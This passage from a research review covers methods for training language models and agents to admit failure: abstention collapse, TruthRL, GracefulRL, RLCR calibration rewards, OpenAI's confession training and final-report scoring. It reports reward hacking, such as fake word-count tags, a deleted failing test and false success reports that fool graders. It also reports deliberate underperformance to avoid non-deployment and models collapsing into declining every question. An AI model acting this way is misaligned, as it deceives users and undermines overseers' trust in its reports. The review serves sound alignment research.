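This happens only when the model answers less often than about once per group. When answers are common, the developer's threshold still determines whether training favors answering. For questions between the two thresholds, training discourages answers when they are common and encourages them when they are rare, so the model settles at a low rate of answering that depends more on the group size than on the penalty. Che and colleagues confirmed the pattern by calculating every possible group exactly and by training an add-on with four adjustable numbers on top of a fixed language model. With groups of 256 instead of 64, the crossover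 point was 3.8 times lower, close to the predicted factor of 4.

A model that very rarely answers also has little to learn from. If it answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain no answer. Some developers discard these groups and sample new ones until they have a full batch. Each training step then changes the model more but takes many more samples. Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups doesn't change the average update per sampled response, so the model collapses after the same amount of sampling.

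Leaving out the division, as He and colleagues did, restores the intended threshold. But the 1.5-billion-parameter models collapsed even without the division.

### Models that learned to decline without collapsing

TruthRL is the main evidence that rewarding admissions need not teach a model to give up. Zhang and colleagues trained models with TruthRL's standard rewards, and none stopped answering. The models answered between 20% and 90% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. On average across nine combinations of the two, 26.9% of their answers were wrong. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the original models and withheld the answers whose meaning varied most when the same question was repeated. When the original models answered as many questions as the trained ones, 31.3% of their answers were wrong.

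Training produced most of that advantage by improving the models' answers. The TruthRL models were no better at choosing what to decline. On the questions they declined, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time, and among the original models' answers that were withheld, 84.6% were wrong.

*TIAR* tries to make TruthRL's reward depend on how hard each question is. It calculates the share p̂ of attempted answers in a group that are right, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every response that declined. If one of six attempts is right, each response that declined gains 0.67. If five of six are right, it loses 0.67. TIAR adds this after dividing by the standard deviation, because changing the reward beforehand would also change the group's average and weaken the push towards rare right answers. In a test of the simpler version, which changes the reward directly, accuracy fell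 by 0.76 percentage points.

In a single run of 20 training steps, TIAR was better than TruthRL at identifying questions to decline on only 17 of 31 sets of test questions, while keeping its accuracy about the same. TIAR's adjustment also doesn't address the trap that Gao and colleagues describe. When a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, p̂ is 0, so declining gets a full extra point on top of an advantage that was already positive.

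Che and colleagues give three reasons why these successes don't contradict their theory. First, both methods set the penalty at 1, so the threshold is already 1/2 and the division has no larger penalty to erase. Second, collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, which may not be true of carefully selected training questions or questions that come with search results. Third, where that condition holds, a rising average reward could be a sign of collapse.

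The second reason can't be the whole explanation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 41% of the Natural Questions it attempted and the Qwen model on 34%, so at a penalty of 1 both lost points on average by answering. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, after training with TruthRL's rewards, Llama declined 54% of the questions and Qwen declined 83%. Qwen's share of right answers fell by half, but neither model gave up completely. When answering loses points on average, collapse seems possible but not certain, and details such as the batch size can decide whether it happens.

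### An objective that keeps success alive

Arora and colleagues keep the usual rewards of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1, but change what training maximizes. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, P(success) + c × P(fallback), and they found few values of c at which this works. In the maze, where hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error, the network gave up when c was 0.3, and lower values were not much better. At 0.1 it stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. Adding a bonus for random behavior didn't help. This fits the theory of Che and colleagues, because the effect of such a bonus on training also fades as one choice becomes dominant.

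Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

where "no error" means either a success or a fallback. The logarithm matters most when success is rare. Suppose that c is 0.4, the model never makes errors, and it chooses between success and fallback with probabilities p and 1 − p. This is the push towards success under each objective:

| Probability of success, p | Average reward: 0.6 × p(1 − p) | GracefulRL: 0.6 × (1 − p) |
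|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| 0.01% | 0.00006 | 0.60 |

The slope of log p is 1/p, which cancels the factor of p that shrinks the ordinary gradient. Arora and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the resulting gradient doesn't vanish as a model approaches always falling back or always making errors.

In practice, they divide the credit for success by the number of successes in the group. In a group of 32 with one success and 31 fallbacks, that success gets about 31 times as much weight as each success in a group with 16 successes. With ordinary rewards and c = 0.4, it would get only about twice as much.

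The new objective also changes the best behavior on hard tasks. Suppose attempts at a task succeed with probability q, and the model attempts it with probability a. The chance of success is then aq, and the chance of an error is a(1 − q). Setting the objective's slope in a to zero gives

a = (1 − c)/(1 − q)

or a = 1 if q is at least c. The threshold for always trying is therefore q = c, exactly as with ordinary rewards. But below the threshold a score-maximizer would never try, whereas GracefulRL's objective favors trying some of the time. At c = 0.8, the model should attempt a task with a 40% chance of success one time in three. These attempts keep the model learning, but they also produce errors that an ordinary reward would have discouraged.

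The proof concerns the exact gradient, but a real training run has to estimate it from samples. If a group of samples contains no successes, the first term of the objective contributes nothing, and training only moves the model from errors to fallbacks. This is probably why even GracefulRL collapsed in the maze at c = 0.8 when Arora and colleagues sampled 16 or 32 attempts per maze. With 64 attempts, it still succeeded some of the time.

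### From competition mathematics to Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues next trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. Each problem came with one of five instructions, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", and each instruction had its own value of c. In a separate test at c = 0.4, ordinary training made the smaller model decline every training problem. By the end of training with GracefulRL, 21% of the same model's answers were right and it declined 58% of the problems.

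On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model made errors on 79.1% of problems when told to always answer. With the most cautious instruction, it made errors on only 8.9%, and its success rate fell by just 3.1 points. Most of its wrong answers had become admissions. But its success rate was at most 21% under the first instruction and therefore at most 18% under the second, so no more than about two-thirds of the answers it gave under the second were right. A model with accurate confidence estimates that maximized its score at c = 0.8 would answer only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right.

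The model often explained its decision in its reasoning. After failing to find a method for one geometry problem, it wrote that it was "not confident in solving this problem at this moment" and declined to answer. A model trained with pass/fail rewards expressed similar doubts and then guessed.

Tying the reward for declining to the model's current success rate had helped in the maze but worked badly here. The smaller model had almost stopped declining by step 260. The larger one declined about 30% of problems for a while, then abruptly stopped around step 850. With this reward, the models didn't learn to give up, but they went back to guessing.

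The caution learned on mathematics carried over to other subjects. AbstentionBench includes questions with no good answer, such as ones with missing information, in fields including history and medicine. Its F1 score is high only if the model declines to answer most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.472 with a mildly optimistic instruction and 0.677 with the most cautious one. The developer's general-purpose version of the model scored 0.590.

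The closest test to an agent's work was Minesweeper. The model uncovers one square per turn on a grid with hidden mines, and each uncovered square shows how many mines are next to it. Clearing the board is a success, hitting a mine is an error, and reaching the last turn without doing either is a fallback. Arora and colleagues tested each version on 500 new boards:

| Training | c | Success | Error |
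|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary rewards | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At c = 0.5, rewarding the fallback made the model both safer and more successful. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safely leads to positions that are easier to win from. But success didn't improve at c = 0.25, so the effect isn't consistent. With ordinary rewards at c = 0.5, the model ended up taking the fallback every time.

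The model trained only on success hit far more mines in the second half of the game. As time runs out and a win becomes less likely, a safe move earns nothing, while a risky one might still win the game. An agent with two steps left and a failing fix is in a similar position under pass/fail grading. It loses no reward by trying something drastic, such as overwriting a configuration file it doesn't understand, even if that leaves the user worse off.

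In Minesweeper, the model is rewarded for failing safely, not for reporting failure honestly. The game determines whether the model hit a mine, and the model never has to describe what happened. Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or other long tasks because of the computing required, and they note that the right fallback can be hard to define and differs between domains. For a bug-fixing agent, the fallback might be to restore the original code and tell the user which tests still fail. A program can easily check that the code was restored, but checking what the agent told the user means comparing it with the test results.

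## Can the report be graded separately from the task?

Rewarding an agent for admitting failure can teach it to give up, because it can admit failure instead of attempting the task or claiming success. A developer can instead score the work as usual, regardless of what the agent says about it, and add a second score for how accurately the agent describes the work. An honest report then doesn't reduce the agent's task reward.

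The second score can apply to a probability the agent attaches to its work, a separate confession it writes afterward, or its ordinary final report.

### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose an agent submits a bug fix and states the probability that the fix is right. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the fix is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. An agent that says 90% scores 0.01 if the fix is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

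If the true chance of being right is q, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

The choice of c affects only the second term, which is smallest when c equals q. If q = 0.6, the agent's average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the best average result. Using the plain difference instead of its square may look reasonable, but it isn't proper. The same agent would average 0.48 by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%, so it would do best to exaggerate.

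Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into a training reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

correct − (correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
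| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

An agent that knows it has failed gets 0 for saying so and −1 for claiming certain success. If it is unsure, it can still submit the work with a low stated probability of success and gain something if the work is right. When the work has probability q of being right, the agent earns the most on average by stating q, which gives an average score of q². Because q² rises with q, the agent also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved both properties.

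This reward is closely related to the exam rule from Kalai and colleagues, under which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at a confidence target of t. A model could state its confidence once and then face every target from 0 to 1, answering whenever its confidence is above the target. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the exam scores over all the targets, with any positive weights, gives a proper scoring rule. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on each target, the average is exactly RLCR's reward. So a developer doesn't have to choose one threshold for everyone, and each user can decide how confident the agent must be before they rely on its work.

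If the grader passes some wrong work, an agent graded on its stated confidence scores best by reporting its chance of passing rather than its chance of being right. For example, if the work has a 5% chance of being right, and the grader passes all correct work and one in ten wrong results, the agent does best by reporting 14.5%.

### How well did it work?

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level.

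The table shows each version's accuracy and its calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

| Training | Right | Calibration error | Right, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
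| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pass/fail model's errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are almost exactly what it would have gotten by reporting 100% confidence every time, since it answered 37% and 46% of the questions wrong. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

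The reward affected calibration much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. Asking the pass/fail model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 62% of the time and assigns 62% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 69% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable. On unfamiliar questions, the model was still overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

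RLCR may also reduce accuracy more in other settings. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared it with pass/fail training on mathematics problems. Accuracy was lower with RLCR for all three models, at 66.0% instead of 66.6% for one, 54.8% instead of 56.9% for another, and 52.1% instead of 59.5% for the third. Lee and Lee were testing a rival method, so they may not have tuned RLCR as carefully as its inventors did. But *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training updates that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration. Such a conflict is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which identifies the best possible behavior but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

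### Why being right has to count for more

The reward for correctness is essential. Suppose a developer trained an agent on the Brier score alone to make its stated confidence accurate. An agent that honestly states a 40% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it hands in nonsense and states a 0% chance, its penalty is 0. Che and colleagues point out that this reward encourages a model to do worse on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right, and then to report its failure truthfully. This resembles the earlier problem of an agent that undoes its own work to get credit for accurately admitting failure.

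If a right answer also earns α points, a model that states its true chance averages

αq − q(1 − q) = (α − 1)q + q²

The table shows how this average changes when the model improves from no chance of success on a hard question to a 10% chance.

| Points for a right answer, α | Change in average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 (Brier score alone) | −0.09 |
| 1 (RLCR) | +0.01 |
| 2 | +0.11 |

Damani and colleagues proved that improvement always raises the reward when α = 1, but on questions the model never gets right, the first step of improvement hardly raises it. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α greater than 1, and they used 2 in their experiments.

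Tan and colleagues tested what happens when correctness counts for too little. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of multi-paragraph questions, again removing some of the evidence. This is how often it was right after training:

| Reward | All evidence present | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
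| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When trained on the Brier score alone, the model got almost nothing right on any of the four question sets, whereas pass/fail training brought it to 95% on the easiest mathematics problems. Under the rewards that encouraged failure, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Doubling the penalty gives honest effort a lower expected reward than deliberate failure whenever the chance of success is below 50%. As expected, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the questions with the least evidence. But doubling the penalty had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems, while on a harder set the model's accuracy fell to zero. Analyzing the incentive can therefore identify risky rewards, but it can't predict how badly a particular run will go.

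A reward that never favors failure can still reduce accuracy. One such reward, which penalizes overconfidence especially heavily, reduced accuracy on the easiest third of the harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%. RLCR reduced it by only about two points.

### Answer everything now, withhold answers later

Che and colleagues use this kind of reward to prevent the collapse they found in models that could decline to answer. During training, the model has to answer every question and report its confidence. A separate rule, applied only after training, withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

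This removes the problem that trapped their earlier models, in which the push toward answering weakened as answers became rare. The push on a reported confidence is 2(q − c), which shrinks only as the confidence approaches the model's actual accuracy. If the confidence (c) has fallen to 1% on a question the model gets right 95% of the time (q), the push is 1.88, close to its maximum of 2. The model also keeps producing answers to learn from.

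The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mix of questions that had made it decline almost everything. Among questions it was good at, the share on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, confidence cleared the threshold on 98% of these questions by the end, and accuracy reached 94%.

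In these experiments, a linear probe read the model's confidence from its internal activity after the question and before the answer, rather than from a confidence the model stated in words. RLCR shows that stated confidence can work too. But an agent gets most of the useful information during the task, such as an error from its last function call, and neither the probe experiments nor RLCR involved long tasks of that kind.

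A single probability also leaves out most of what a user needs. If an agent migrates a database and reports a 70% chance of success, the user doesn't know which records to check.

### A second output that only has to be honest

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a fuller account from a model. After the model answers, it receives a system message requesting a confession. The confession lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, explains whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate model grades the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

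The confession's score trains only the confession and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can admit it and keep whatever reward it got by cheating. A model that followed every instruction gets just as much credit for accurately saying so. This avoids the main danger of rewarding admissions, because a model can't increase its reward by failing on purpose and confessing.

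OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking this way and tried it on tests that differed from the training tasks and were meant to provoke cheating, scheming, made-up facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess 4.4% of the time. From OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of the runs, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of those.

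Most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So confessions are better at exposing bluffs than honest errors. In the earlier water-bottle example, an agent could confess that the return function gave an error, but it probably couldn't confess to returning the wrong item if the function had confirmed the return as normal.

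*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a somewhat improved training run, compares confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name a specific instruction it had broken instead of saying it wasn't sure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well.

Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. The graders counted many of these borderline cases as failures to confess.

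### Can the confession grader be fooled?

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can be the easiest way to earn the confession reward even when the grader is weak, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its confession grader is hard to fool. On a hard programming task, for example, an honest attempt might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Even if the confession grader accepts half of all false denials, a model that used the trick does better by confessing as long as the grader accepts more than half of its true confessions.

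They expect true confessions to pass more often because evidence of cheating is easy to produce and check. To verify a confession, a grader only has to look at the fault the model points out, whereas it would have to look for every possible fault to verify that a program has none.

OpenAI tested this by using a grader that was bad at counting. The task was to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, alternating between 12 and 18 in one example. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the count was right, and the grader caught fewer of the wrong counts as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

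This is encouraging, but it depends on the grader believing true confessions more often than false denials. Word counts are a favorable case, because anyone can count the words in a sentence once the confession identifies it. A grader would find it harder to refute an agent's false claim to have read a long document carefully. If it accepted 95% of such claims and 90% of true confessions, training would favor denying the failure. The model judges that rated honest failures as worse than false successes had roughly this weakness.

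An independent replication tried the word-count task with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. A smaller model graded the answers, and a program that counted the words graded the confessions. Over 100 training steps, the model's texts met all the word counts in at most 10% of runs, but its confessions became more accurate. The model had to be prompted to write a count after each sentence because it didn't discover the trick on its own. Since a program checked the confessions exactly, the result doesn't show whether a weak grader would have been enough to improve them.

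The replication also found that telling the model at test time that failed answers would count against it didn't make its confessions less honest. But explicitly instructing it to claim full compliance reduced honest confessions to about 3%, with or without training. In a separate test on untrained models, requiring them to number every word before confessing removed most of the errors. This suggests that most false confessions came from not checking rather than from deliberate concealment.

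### More honest, or more thorough?

The same explanation may apply to OpenAI's results. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before it was trained to confess. When OpenAI's researchers examined the cases where it had failed to confess at that stage, they found no deliberate omissions. Their tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer but weren't designed to make it lie in the confession. There may have been little dishonesty to remove, in which case training mainly taught the model to look harder for its own faults.

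Another possibility is that the model learned what the grader rewarded. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the grader gave higher scores to longer confessions, which might mention more faults just because they are longer. False confessions also became slightly more common on some tests. But adapting to that grader can't easily explain the whole improvement, because a different grader with different instructions scored the final tests.

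The weak-grader experiment is the best evidence that training can keep confessions honest while the answers get less honest. But it had no comparison run with the same flawed task reward and no confession training, so we can't tell whether confessions would have become more accurate anyway as the model came to rely on an obvious trick.

It's also unclear whether a model treats the confession as a separate kind of output with its own rules. Researchers at Anthropic tried to create such an output by training models to write only the truth inside a marked block. The models still lied inside the block about things they had learned or been pushed to lie about. None of the researchers' methods for setting the block apart worked better than training the model to be more honest in general. OpenAI's researchers are cautiously optimistic that their version will work better with more training.

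For a user, thoroughness may be nearly as valuable as honesty, since either one reveals the failure. The difference matters if a model later has a strong reason to hide something, because more careful checking would help it find the fault but wouldn't make it report it.

### The user still gets the first report

A truthful confession doesn't correct the message that came before it. With confessions added to the earlier group of four attempts, the false message that fooled the model judge would still have an advantage of +0.5, because the confession doesn't affect the message's reward. Training would make the false message more common and the confession more accurate at the same time. Something similar happened in the word-count experiment, where the answers fooled the grader more often as the confessions improved.

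OpenAI accepts this limit and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior, not prevent it. A company could ask the agent for a confession after every task and show it to the user. That would help, but the user would then have two conflicting accounts of the same task.

Using confessions to correct the task reward would undermine the method. Suppose a false claim has earned 1 point and an honest confession is worth 0.5. If the developer takes back the point after a confession, a model that responds to its total reward does better by denying that the claim was false. The developer can still use confessions to find faulty graders and fix them for future runs, but the more directly a confession reduces the model's reward, the less reason there is to expect honesty.

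Confessions also cover only what the model is asked about. Barak and colleagues note that a model's private reasoning can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. In their preliminary comparison, a monitor often did better with the reasoning than with the confession, although many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether the model had done anything wrong.

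### The same work with three reports

A more direct approach is to score the final report. Yang and colleagues propose comparing three reports on the same work: one that overstates what the agent did, one that describes it accurately, and one that hedges too much. All three get the same credit for the task, and each report also gets its own score.

A real case from Yang and colleagues shows how this could work. An agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to run in. The test passed, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it. The task credit below is therefore 0. The report scores are only illustrative, since Yang and colleagues don't specify any.

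| Report on the plugin | Task credit | Report score | Advantage among the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It should start normally" | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "It passed a test by itself; I have not tested it in the real program" | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| "I can't say whether anything works" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a developer used these scores in GRPO, the faithful report would have a positive advantage even though the work failed, which can't happen under pass/fail grading. The method would also work on tasks the agent always fails, because it needs only one attempt at the task and several reports on it.

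The third report is meant to prevent a different kind of cheating. If the score only counted false claims, an agent could get a perfect score by claiming nothing. In another case, an agent said it had added explanatory pop-ups in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had no working pop-up. A faithful correction would identify that button and keep the rest of the claim. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know what the agent had accomplished.

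This approach could save users some of the work of finding the problem themselves. When users challenged a false claim in the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

Nobody has yet trained an agent this way, and Yang and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on an automatic checker, because optimizing against an imperfect one may teach agents to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a project in which a model learned to predict what tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate.

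Their own checker, which found 87% of unfaithful claims, also wrongly flags about 2% of faithful ones. The reports in their test averaged nearly six claims each. If the errors were independent, about one in eight fully faithful reports of that length would have at least one false alarm. A score that required a report to have no flags would therefore favor short reports. In one false alarm, an agent said an installation command had created a file. The command normally does so, but the checker flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward. Training an agent to avoid such flags could make it waste steps on unnecessary checks.

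### What the grader has to know

None of these designs takes away task reward for an honest account, but they need different information.

| Design | What the grader needs | What the user gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Whether the work is right | A number | If bad work passes, the number is too high |
| Confession | Enough evidence to judge the agent's account of itself | A second report, if someone asks for it | The first report can stay false |
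| Score for the final report | A full record of what the agent did | A more accurate final report | The agent can learn to word claims so that the checker misses them |

A stated probability suits tasks with reliable tests. A program can compare the number with the outcome without reading the report, so persuasive writing can't raise the score. Confessions need the least outside information. OpenAI's grader doesn't need the task's right answer, so a developer can add confessions to almost any training task. Checking the final report requires detailed records, but not knowledge of whether the work succeeded. A checker could approve the faithful report on the plugin without being told that the plugin would freeze.

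The coding agent described earlier deleted a failing test and announced that it had converted the tests. If the remaining tests passed, the agent could honestly state a high probability that its work would pass, and the user would learn nothing about the deletion. A confession would reveal the deletion if the agent recognized that it was supposed to keep every test. A checker with the full record could see the deletion directly and compare it with the announcement.
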